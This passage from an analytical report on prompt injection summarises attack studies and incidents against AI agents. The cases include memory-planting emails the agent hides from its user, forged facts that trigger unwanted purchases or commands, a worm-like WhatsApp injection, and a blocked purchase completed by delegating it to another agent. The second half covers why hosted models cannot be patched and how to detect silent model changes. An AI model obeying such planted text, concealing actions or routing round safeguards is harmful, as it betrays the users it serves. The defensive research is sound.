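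The researchers trained a language model, MemGhost, to write these emails. They trained it against a copy of a personal agent, rewarding emails that got the agent to save the note without mentioning it in its reply. The trained model writes one email and needs no feedback from the victim.

On 56 new test cases, the full attack succeeded in 87.5 percent of runs against OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 percent against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit and Sonnet 4.6. A run counted as a success only if the agent saved the note, did not mention it, and gave a different answer because of it in a later session. These rates are for agents that work in the background; success rates were generally lower when the user could see the reply. Crude versions of the attack mostly failed.

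No real user lost anything, since all of this happened in isolated test runs. The runs began with the email already in the inbox, so the rates don't show how many such emails would get past a spam filter. But the attack needs no error in the agent's code, because the attacker's text links two things the agent has to do for its job, reading mail and writing notes.

The other July attack is subtler because the planted text forges a fact that the agent relies on, such as who wrote a comment or which button is which, and contains no instructions. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes the work, by a team from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the firm Largosoft. Agents receive such facts as text, with punctuation between fields, and an attacker can imitate that punctuation inside a review or a comment.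 The imitation doesn't need to be exact. Chen and colleagues found the same when they misspelled the markers that open a new task.

The team built three attacks on tools already in use:

- On a shopping page, a planted review copied the identifier of a real button. A browser agent that meant to click "Read More" clicked "Buy Now" and placed an order. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
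- On GitHub, a stranger's comment appeared to come from a project's maintainer. When the user asked for the maintainer's fix, the coding agent proposed the stranger's command and ran it once the user approved. The targets were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.
- A proposed code change contained a forged record of a safety check that had never run. The agent read the record, judged the code safe and moved to merge it, again subject to the user's approval.

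Most of these tools ask for the user's approval before doing anything risky, but this gave little protection. The browser agent asked for permission to click on an element without saying which one or why. The coding agents did show their reasoning, but it was based on the forged facts, so the user had little reason to object. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's invented travel approval works the same way. A defence that looks for injected instructions would find none in either case.

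In August, researchers from the security firm Zenity showed at the Black Hat conference how a web page could take over Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that they asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on the social network X. The newsletter's page contained hidden instructions to open the user's logged-in WhatsApp session and send a message to every contact, and the agent followed them. The message asked each contact to sign up for the same newsletter, so contacts who also used such an agent could spread the attack further. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had predicted injections that spread like worms.

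Atlas's filters against such instructions were built to catch English. The researchers also mixed the hidden instructions with the user's real request and told the agent that it was in a test environment with invented contacts. In a second experiment, they got Atlas to put a tablet in the cart of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase itself, but not from asking another company's agent to do it. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, which completed the purchase without any injected text.

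Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas's protections with updates earlier in the year, but this leaves unclear whether the improvement is in the model, the filters or both. Zenity found more than 20 problems across browsers and extensions from five companies, and considered Atlas the best protected of the products it tested.

An application can also warn the user too late, only after running hostile code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* covers an attack by the research team Salt Labs on Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. When the team sent an ordinary hidden instruction, Manus recognised it and warned the user. The team then sent a small program in an obscure notation that hides what the code does. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display it, and in doing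 so ran the program on its server. It warned the user afterwards. The program was a harmless test statement, and Manus has since been fixed.

### How much hostile text is on the web?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search for prompt injections that people had already put online, whereas demonstrations show what an attacker could do. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for exact matches to 3,963 phrases they had compiled as typical of prompt injection, most of them variations on familiar commands such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. They added 3,346 matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet.

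Many matches were harmless, such as articles that explain prompt injection. The reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected them and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Only the Common Crawl part allows an estimate of how common injections are. They appeared on 9,676 of its 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 in a million. Those pages belonged to just 285 hosts, because one operator can put the same text on thousands of pages.

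The website's own operator was responsible for 81 percent of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18 percent came from people who publish on someone else's platform, such as employers with job advertisements. Fewer than 2 percent were in comments and other contributions by visitors.

The team also sorted all 15,387 injections by aim. Some had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

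| Aim | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---:|---|
| Disrupt the system that reads the page | 8,894 | An order to produce random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | A ban on using the page to train a model |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | A request for a telltale phrase in a job application |
| Replace the model's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | A general order to do something else |
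| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | A demand for a positive review |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | A request for the system prompt or access keys |

Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. An owner who tells a crawler to output nonsense is interfering with someone else's software, but the crawler may be collecting pages without permission, and Khodayari and colleagues don't take sides. The 13 injections meant to extract secrets are the most similar to EchoLeak, and they mainly target customer-support agents like the bicycle shop's. Another 157 contain destructive commands for databases or operating systems.

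About 87 percent of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Others were in comments in the page's code, or in text too small or too pale to read. Of the affected Common Crawl pages for which the team found a copy archived a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection at that time.

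To see how often such text works, the team drew 100 different injections from its collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. Adding up the results, the model followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent. The format mattered a great deal:

- With plain text, from which all the page's code had gone, models followed 3.9 percent of the injections. The smallest models, with up to eight billion weights, followed 8 percent.
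- With the page's code, or with a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, the rate was 1.1 percent.
- With the server's complete response, including headers, it was 0.2 percent.

The code may help a model recognise that the text was hidden from human readers. But a low rate doesn't always mean that the model resisted the injection. About a fifth of the runs with the page's code and a quarter of those with the complete response ended in an error, usually because the input was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

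The two commercial models without public weights, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, together followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs. MemGhost succeeded in 87.5 percent of runs against an agent that also used GPT-5.4. The tests were very different, since the web study asked for a summary and MemGhost gave the model a mailbox, a memory and file tools, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat the web study as a measure of GPT-5.4's safety. The injections on the web were mostly stock phrases, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of them, while MemGhost's emails came from training against a similar agent.

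Stock phrases may be so common in the results partly because the researchers searched for familiar commands. Of the injections they confirmed, 99 percent tried to replace the model's task outright. The EchoLeak email read like a request to a colleague and contained none of the obvious phrases, so the search would probably have missed it even on a public page. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed disguised injections and those in other languages, and that they did not look for text inside images. They present their count as a lower bound.

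Google also searched Common Crawl and found that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Khodayari and colleagues, who note that Google gave no estimate of how common they were. Without that estimate, the rise is hard to interpret. It could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, and a single operator who adds a line to every page of a large site could account for much of it. Still, the rise suggests that the October 2025 count is already out of date.

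### Criminal use and attacks without a trace

Two reports from 2026 describe more direct signs of criminal interest. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. On 7 October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails that try to deceive the person who opens them and also contain hidden instructions for that person's AI assistant.

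These reports are evidence of intent. The emails Barracuda found show that somebody tried the attack on real mailboxes, which the web study could not show, but a hidden instruction in an email does not prove that an assistant obeyed it. There are many possible targets, though. TechRadar quotes a 2026 Menlo report in which 36 percent of consumers had given an AI agent access to their email and 20 percent to their financial accounts.

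No one can work out the number of victims from these sources. Common Crawl holds public pages, so it contains no private mail or customer records and little of what people post behind a login. A website can also show hostile text only to visitors that look like AI agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. Injections can also disappear. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages that had injections in the body, and about a third of those injections were gone.

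Victims are also unlikely to notice an attack. An employee whose data was stolen through EchoLeak would have seen a broken image, and the owner of a personal agent with a false memory would have seen a normal reply. Microsoft's assurance that nobody exploited EchoLeak has some value, because any stolen data would have had to pass through a Microsoft service where the company could look for it. Most developers have no similar way to check. In the bicycle shop's log, for example, a leak would look like an ordinary query and reply.

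## Why can the ways of failing not be listed in advance?

Engineers often start making a system safe by listing the ways it can fail. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method from military and aerospace engineering, they write down what each part of the system should do, how it can fail, what each failure would cause and what they will do about it. Security reviews of software work in much the same way, except that an attacker may choose the inputs.

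Suppose the bicycle shop's website has a function that looks up orders. It accepts an eight-digit order number and should return the order if it belongs to the customer who is asking. A reviewer might write:

| Way of failing | Effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The input is not eight digits | The database may run it as a command | Reject it, and use a parameterised query |
| The order belongs to someone else | Private data leaks | Compare the customer on the order with the customer asking |
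| The database does not respond | The page hangs | Stop waiting after five seconds |

The reviewer may forget a row, but has good ways to look for gaps. The function accepts few kinds of input, its specification gives the right output for each, and its code shows which inputs it treats alike. The lines of code that handle one valid number correctly will also run for the next.

### What is missing for a language model

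A model accepts any text. According to *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, GPT-5 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The number of possible emails of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, is therefore

200,000^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^530

A computer that had tested a billion possible emails every second since the universe began would have tested about 4 × 10^26 by now. Most possible emails are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each of 100 positions, there would be 10^100 emails to test.

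Nobody can divide a language model's possible inputs into a few groups and test one example from each, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights instead of readable code. Programmers can test ordinary software this way even when it has too many possible inputs to test them all. A comment box that takes 100 characters from a keyboard with 95 symbols has about 10^198 possible inputs, but the program stores every comment in the same way, and a programmer can read the code to confirm it.

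No specification gives the correct response to every text, either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks the sources of instructions, but someone still has to apply the ranking to each case. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. The assistant should send the report if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but not if the user asked for a summary.

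Even people who write such cases for a living don't always agree on them. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests for which two annotators checked 111 draft cases. One question was whether the user's request settled the disputed decision and the attacker wanted something inconsistent with it. The annotators agreed on the answer in 85 percent of the cases, although the team had designed the cases to make it clear.

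Failure analysis can still start from the harmful outcomes. The support-mail assistant has two tools, so its developer can list the harmful things it might do with them, such as looking up the wrong customer or writing to the wrong address. But the developer cannot list the texts that would cause the assistant to do these things.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A developer can be ignorant of an attack in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

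- **An unseen wording of a known trick.** The testers know that an email may contain a false order from the manager, but they haven't tried this phrasing, this language or this place in the email.
- **An unknown trick.** Nobody on the defending side has thought of the mechanism.
- **An unknown channel into the context.** The attacker's text arrives by a route that the developer has overlooked or considers safe.

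More test cases help with unseen wordings, provided the model has learned something general from its training. They do little against unknown tricks, because nobody knows what to test for. Channels are easier to list, since the developer builds the harness and can write down every source it reads. The list goes out of date when someone adds a feature, and it can be incomplete from the start if the provider adds text or a document contains characters that people can't see.

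### Tokens, suffixes and characters that nobody had tested

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the tokens of two older models by the similarity of their vectors when they noticed that some odd tokens kept turning up near the centres of the groups (*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, 2023). When they put these tokens into prompts, GPT-3 models behaved bizarrely. Rumbelow and Watkins called this a "previously undocumented failure mode" in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). Many of the tokens also made the answers vary at a setting where the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

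Glitch tokens are strings in a model's vocabulary that the model has learned almost nothing about. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) traces them to the separation between building a vocabulary and training a model, which means a string can enter the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in the training text. Ordinary tests relied on the assumption that a model had learned its own vocabulary.

Once the problem was known, researchers could search for it systematically, because a vocabulary is finite. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one task for 22,026 of its 128,256 tokens, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B for 29,451 of 248,320. This class is much broader than the bizarre tokens of 2023, since it includes tokens whose letters the model merely miscounts. They also cite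 reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

A list of one model's glitch tokens can miss many of another's. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama 2 models of different sizes had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common, although they share a design and a vocabulary. Testing each token on its own also leaves out combinations, and Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary allows about 16 billion ordered pairs of tokens.

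Glitch tokens mostly make a model unreliable, but optimised nonsense suffixes, which Zou and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, were designed as attacks. They are found by the same kind of computer search as the optimised attacks on StruQ, but the attacker adds the string to a forbidden request to make the model comply. The suffixes often look like gibberish, so testers who tried only persuasive prompts a person might write would not have found them. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, notes that these suffixes transfer between models, so an attacker can search on a model whose weights are public and try the result on a hosted one.

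Invisible characters also undermined the assumption that a person who reads a document sees everything the model reads. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes characters that control layout or have fallen out of use, many of which are invisible on screen. A researcher had used them against Microsoft Copilot by 2024. Graves tested their effect on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic with 30 trivia questions. Each question contained a second, different answer in invisible characters, and a model failed if it gave only that answer.

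Without tools, the models failed in at most 17 percent of runs. When Graves gave them a tool for running Python code, the failure rate rose from 17 to 71 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.1 to 21 percent for GPT-5.2. With the tool, the models could write a small program to decode the hidden text. A reviewer who examined the characters and the tool separately might have seen no problem with either.

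These rates overstate the danger from a stranger's document, because in most runs the system prompt included a hint that mentioned the invisible characters or explained how to decode them. An attacker who controls only the document could not add that hint. Without it, the models failed in at most 1.1 percent of runs when they lacked the tool and at most 11 percent when they had it.

A filter that deletes invisible characters needs a list of which ones to delete. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a data file. It warns that other programs may display them differently. Some invisible characters also have legitimate uses, for instance in Indian scripts and emoji, so a filter that removes them all will damage ordinary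 text.

### Instructions in a file of instructions

Three studies from 2026 cover failures that earlier tests of prompt injection had largely missed. One is about skills, folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task such as making presentations. The user installs a skill, often from a stranger, and the agent opens the full instructions when it needs them.

Many defences assume that outside text is data and should contain no instructions to follow. This assumption fails for skills, which users install for their instructions. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) planted harmful lines in 23 skills and paired them with tasks to make 202 test cases. Some lines were plainly destructive, while the harm in others depended on context. For example, an instruction to back up every document to an outside server is sensible if the firm runs the server, but it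 lets an attacker who controls the server steal the documents.

When no rule covered the context-dependent instructions, agents carried them out in 41 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model. Not all of these cases are clearly failures, because the agent could not know who owned the server. A rule forbidding the action generally lowered the rate, but not to zero. Carrying out the plainly harmful instructions is more clearly a failure, and the rate for a single attempt ranged from 8.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

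When attackers delivered hostile text through skills, old tricks still worked, and success still depended on the text's wording and placement. Schmotz and colleagues moved the same injection to different lines of a file. Its position affected success more than anything else they varied, while the user's task made little difference, so a developer who tested one position would have learned little about the others.

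### False facts about the task in progress

In most earlier tests, a planted instruction sent the agent to do a different task. Zhang and colleagues, a team at Amazon, studied attacks that leave the task alone and corrupt its result. In one of their cases, an agent has to settle a refund. The platform's record shows an authorised amount of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives a higher figure. The agent would issue a refund with the same tool either way, so the attack would change only the amount.

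The team built 90 such cases in three simulated workplaces. For each case, it wrote texts that aimed at the same harmful result by targeting different beliefs of the agent: what it should achieve, which rule applies, what would follow from an action, which actions are possible, what a figure means and what is currently true. The team tested the texts on five models, first with no defence and then with a program that looks for injections and removes them. The table gives the average share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

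| What the planted text tries to change | No defence | Detection and removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| The goal | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The expected consequences | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of something observed | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

A false fact worked only slightly better than a false goal when there was no defence, but five times as often as a false goal when the defence was in place. In a closer look at two of the models, the program completely removed about 80 percent of the texts that gave the agent a new goal but only about 30 percent of those that misstated a fact or its meaning. A false statement about a refund looks much like the honest statements around it. A developer who tested this defence only with planted orders would have greatly overestimated its protection.

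The July attacks on browser and coding agents used forged facts to exploit the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues propose to define injection by authority, so that text counts as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. This seems better than a definition based on wording, but it requires someone to state who may decide what. In their cases the user states this in the request, but real users rarely do.

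### A seller that steers the user's assistant

Proactive agents use what they know about the user to make suggestions without being asked. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a seller plants instructions in its own product information. Earlier evaluations generally measured only the agent's output, such as whether it recommended the product. Wang and colleagues also measured whether the user then accepted the recommendation.

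The seller knew nothing about the user and needed no private data. It gave the agent general instructions to favour the product, connect it with the user's needs and offer help with the next steps. The agent filled in the details from the user's preferences and past experience, which it could already access.

GPT-5 served as the agent, and six other model set-ups, one of them using GPT-5, played the users. The share of users who chose the seller's product rose from 9.5 to 86.9 percent in the first of three simulated environments, from 15.9 to 62.8 percent in the second and from 27.0 to 60.6 percent in the third. The personal connection mattered most. When GPT-5 also played the user in the first environment, the user accepted the product in 44 percent of cases if the agent was instructed to favour it. Adding the connection to the user's needs raised this to 80 percent, while adding offers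 of help instead lowered it to 34 percent.

No real person took part, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people would give in. The product also always met the user's basic requirements. Still, any list of harmful actions would miss the harm in this study. The agent made a recommendation, which was its job, and could support it with true statements about the product. The recommendation was harmful because of whose interests it served, and a log of tool calls would not show that.

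### The best available list

Chang and colleagues have come closest to a general list of how injections differ. They describe each attack by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether a person can see the text, whether the attack takes effect only under a certain condition, and whether it changes the agent's memory. These properties allow 2^9, or 512, combinations.

The team compared this list with nine existing collections of tests. Each pair of properties can combine in four ways, which makes 144 combinations in all. Of these, 19 appeared in none of the collections, and most of those involved the rarer properties. A collection with thousands of attacks could still cover very few combinations.

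To see whether such gaps matter, the researchers rewrote 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tests, so that each attack waited for a condition, stayed on the user's subject and altered only the content of an action. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 originals but fell for 7 of the new versions (17.5 percent). The researchers chose this model partly because it did well on the originals, so the contrast might be smaller with other models. But the attacks needed no new technique, since all three properties were already known.

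A developer can use this list to find missing tests, much as a reviewer uses a failure analysis. Chang and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they mention two properties it leaves out: whether the attack arrives as text, image or sound, and whether it spreads between agents.

### Ordinary software has unknown bugs too

Unknown failures are normal in software and don't by themselves make it unusable. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a web browser, for example. Programmers run tools that feed random input to their code because they can't think of every dangerous case, and attackers still find some first. EchoLeak itself depended partly on ordinary oversights, such as a filter that missed one notation for links. But comparing prompt injection to ordinary software faults leaves out what happens after someone finds a failure.

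A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary code can usually trace it. In the careless SQL query, for example, the typed text enters the command at one line. The cause of a model's failure is sometimes clear too, as with glitch tokens that hardly appeared in training, but more often it is a guess. Graves found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4 were vulnerable to different ways of writing invisible text and suspected that their vocabularies were the cause, but could not check this from outside. With a false refund figure, there may be no separate fault to find, because the model used the buyer's statement the same way it uses honest ones.

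Repairs can also break things that worked. Tang and colleagues first tried the obvious fix for glitch tokens: stopping the software from assembling them, so that the model receives smaller pieces instead. This fixed 37 percent of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 41 percent in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke 10 and 6 percent of the normal tokens, leaving both models with more faulty tokens than before. For example, the glitch token "rastructure" was a building block for the normal token "Infrastructure".

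The team then found a better repair, which replaces only the faulty tokens, using pieces chosen by testing for each one. Across ten models it fixed 85 percent of them on average, and it broke no normal tokens in a test of the whole vocabulary. A fault in a model can therefore be repaired cleanly, but this repair was possible because the vocabulary is finite and everyone agrees on how to spell a word. There is no finite list of hostile emails to test, and no similar agreement on the right way to handle each one.

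Confirming a repair is harder for the same reason. A programmer who switches to a parameterised query can rerun the original attack and show from the code that no other input can become a command. With a model, the old attack may fail while a close variant still works. On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT seemed free of the glitch, but they could still produce very strange behaviour in OpenAI's playground, a page for trying its models directly.

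Large, old programs in ordinary software can also fail in ways that are hard to predict. Some faults appear only when two events happen in an unlucky order, and a repair in one place can break something far away. But programmers can isolate a troublesome part, simplify it or replace it with one small enough to check completely. A developer who builds an application on a hosted model can do this for the harness, but not for the model.

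## Why can a developer not patch a hosted model?

Suppose the bicycle shop's assistant uses an open-source library to save the attachments that customers send. An attacker gives a file a name that makes the library save it outside the attachments folder, on top of one of the shop's own files. A programmer who maintains the library would repair it in these steps:

1. She runs the library on the hostile attachment and sees the file land in the wrong folder. This happens every time.
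2. She follows the file name through the code to a line that joins it to the folder's path without checking the result.
3. She changes the line so that the library refuses any path outside the folder.
4. She runs the tests. The hostile attachment now fails, and a few hundred ordinary ones still save correctly.
5. She publishes the repaired version under a new number, and the shop's developer installs it.
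6. Anyone who doubts the repair can read the new line and see that every attachment has to pass the check, whatever its name.

If she takes too long, the shop's developer can change the line in his own copy.

### The same repair for a hostile email

Suppose a stranger's email makes the assistant include another customer's details in a reply. The developer has the email, the log of tool calls and the name of the model, and tries to follow the same steps.

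Even reproducing the fault is harder, because the provider's software normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. Suppose the email works in 30 percent of runs. If a change only lowers this to 5 percent, the email would still fail 20 times in a row more than a third of the time, since 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36. The developer therefore needs many runs to tell whether the change fixed the fault or the email failed by chance.

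Finding the faulty line is impossible, because no single one of the model's billions of weights decides which text counts as an instruction. Even the provider, who can see the weights, has no line to correct. That leaves the developer with five things to try:

- He can reword the system prompt, for example by adding that emails never contain orders. This takes minutes and may stop the email he has. It tells him little about the next one, and the assistant may start to ignore honest requests, such as a customer's wish to have her parcel left with a neighbour.
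- He can filter incoming mail for text that looks like an injection, although the EchoLeak email got past such a filter.
- He can remove a tool or narrow it. If the lookup tool only returns the record that belongs to the sender's address, no wording can make it return another. He can confirm this by reading his own code, but the assistant also loses some honest uses, such as helping a customer who writes from a new address.
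- He can switch to another model. The email may fail there, although some attacks transfer between models, and everything he has tested on the old model needs testing again.
- He can report the email to the provider and wait.

Only the provider can retrain the model. It could add this email and a few thousand variations to its training against injections. Unlike the library maintainer's one-line change, training alters weights that the model also uses for translation, programming and everything else its customers do with it, so side effects can be hard to foresee. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, a model trained against injections became more likely to send replies that the user had not asked for. After retraining, the provider can show by testing that fewer of the hostile emails it tried still work, but nobody can confirm by reading the new weights that no other email will.

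Most firms can't patch their operating system or cloud database either, but they manage because those suppliers can find the cause of a fault and confirm the repair. The shop has no such supplier for its model. If it had the weights on its own computers, it would no longer have to wait for anybody, but it would still have no line of code to change.

### What a version name fixes

A developer who can't repair the model would at least like it to stay the same, so that his tests remain valid. The share of a given set of attacks that succeeds depends on three things:

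r = r(θ, s, h)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the software the provider uses to serve the model, and h for the developer's harness, including the system prompt. The developer controls h and can usually keep θ fixed by requesting a snapshot.

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, warns that even snapshots from the same model family can give different results. It recommends using a specific snapshot in production applications and building tests to run whenever the version changes. Developers need to check whether a name refers to a snapshot, because providers also offer aliases, which they redirect to a newer model when they release one.

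Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind an ID will stay the same for the ID's lifetime, and that any update will get a new ID. Older IDs contain a date, but newer ones don't, so they look like aliases. For example, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that the newer IDs switch to new snapshots. The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic's 2025 page *The next generation of Claude Models* told developers that undated aliases would typically move to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

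OpenAI has also begun to leave dates out of its snapshot names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* says that snapshots keep "performance and behavior" consistent, but lists only one for this model, "gpt-5.6-sol". The name "gpt-5.6" is an alias for it. Google makes a weaker promise, that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". Its aliases ending in "latest" can point to a stable, preview or experimental model, and Google emails developers two weeks before it changes the model behind one. On Google's cloud platform, auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model, according to Google's *model versions*.

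| | Name that stays with one model | Name that moves | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every model ID, such as claude-sonnet-4-6 | Undated aliases of models older than the 4.6 generation | At least 60 days for public models |
| OpenAI | Snapshots, such as gpt-5.6-sol | Aliases such as chat-latest | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews |
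| Google | Stable models, such as gemini-3.5-flash, with the word "usually" | Aliases such as gemini-flash-latest | At least 2 weeks for previews |

The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, got a new snapshot on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production, but a developer who used this alias would have had four different models in about three months without changing their own code.

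A snapshot does not keep the software around a model from changing. Anthropic states that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model's ID and weights stay the same, and that such updates occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour. These differences may well be minor for most customers, but a classifier change matters more to a developer worried about injection, whose tests may have passed only because a classifier stopped the attack.

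OpenAI's record for 2026 lists two announced changes of this kind. In February, the company made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster and said that the weights had not changed. In March, it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images and told developers that they needed to do nothing. That advice was sound for an application that only sorts photographs, but a developer who had tested whether GPT-5.4 obeys text hidden in an image would have had reason to repeat the test.

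### Retirement

A developer can't stay on a tested snapshot indefinitely because providers retire old models. Anthropic says it does so to free capacity for new ones.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose snapshot was released with the date 29 September 2025. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that the model would retire on 30 November, 14 months after its release, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. Customers had 61 days to move before requests for the old model would return an error. Anthropic emails those who use the model through its own API, but advises customers of cloud platforms to look up the date themselves. Amazon Bedrock and one of the two Google Cloud versions set their own retirement dates.

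OpenAI gives more time. According to its list of retirements, it announced in June 2026 that it would shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December, 16 months after the date in the snapshot's name. OpenAI reserves the right to retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by buying dedicated capacity.

Sixty days is enough time to change a model's name in a configuration file, but whether it is enough to test an agent against injection depends on how much of the earlier work the developer can repeat automatically. Both companies advise testing the replacement before the old model is retired. In its cloud documentation, Google tells customers who run out of time to switch to the recommended model, test the most important features and deploy as usual.

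### Changes without an announcement

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early evidence that a model can change while people are using it. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the same questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose sharply. GPT-4 did worse partly because it had become less likely to reason step by step when the prompt asked for it. This matters for prompt injection because training that makes a model more or less likely to follow its user's instructions may also change how readily it follows an attacker's, and nobody can tell in which direction without testing.

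Some changes surprise the provider too. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The faults went unnoticed for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Also in 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

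A developer could watch for such changes by giving the model the same examination every hour, but this gets expensive. A cheaper method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Some APIs return them for the few likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt that consists of the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The numbers vary a little between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request together with other people's. The team therefore repeats the request, averages the log probability of each token and compares two dates:

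S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i is the average for token i on the earlier date, b_i is the average on the later date, and n is the number of tokens. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, a program repeatedly shuffles the samples between the two dates and recomputes S each time. If very few shuffles give a value as large as the one from the unshuffled samples, something has changed.

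The team tried this method on 290 altered copies of five small models. The method distinguished altered from unaltered models about as well as a test of 100 algebra questions, or slightly better, and could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with 332 dollars for the algebra questions.

The researchers then checked 189 live endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models with public weights that various firms host for others. Nobody has confirmed these changes. The results are also of little use for judging how commercial models compare, since most of those models don't return log probabilities and so couldn't be tested. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, only 23 percent of the endpoints returned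 them.

The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's text. It depends on a setting called temperature, τ, which controls how much chance there is in the choice of each token. If a model gives two leading tokens the scores z₁ and z₂, and every other token is far behind, it picks the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/τ))

When the scores are equal, p is one half at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the model raises z₁ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p moves to 0.5025, a shift that would take tens of thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, p jumps to 0.99995, and the model almost never gives the other answer. A prompt on which two tokens are almost tied can therefore reveal very small changes at low temperature, whereas one with a clear winner is useless for this purpose. The team finds prompts with near ties by sending random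 inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints the team tested.

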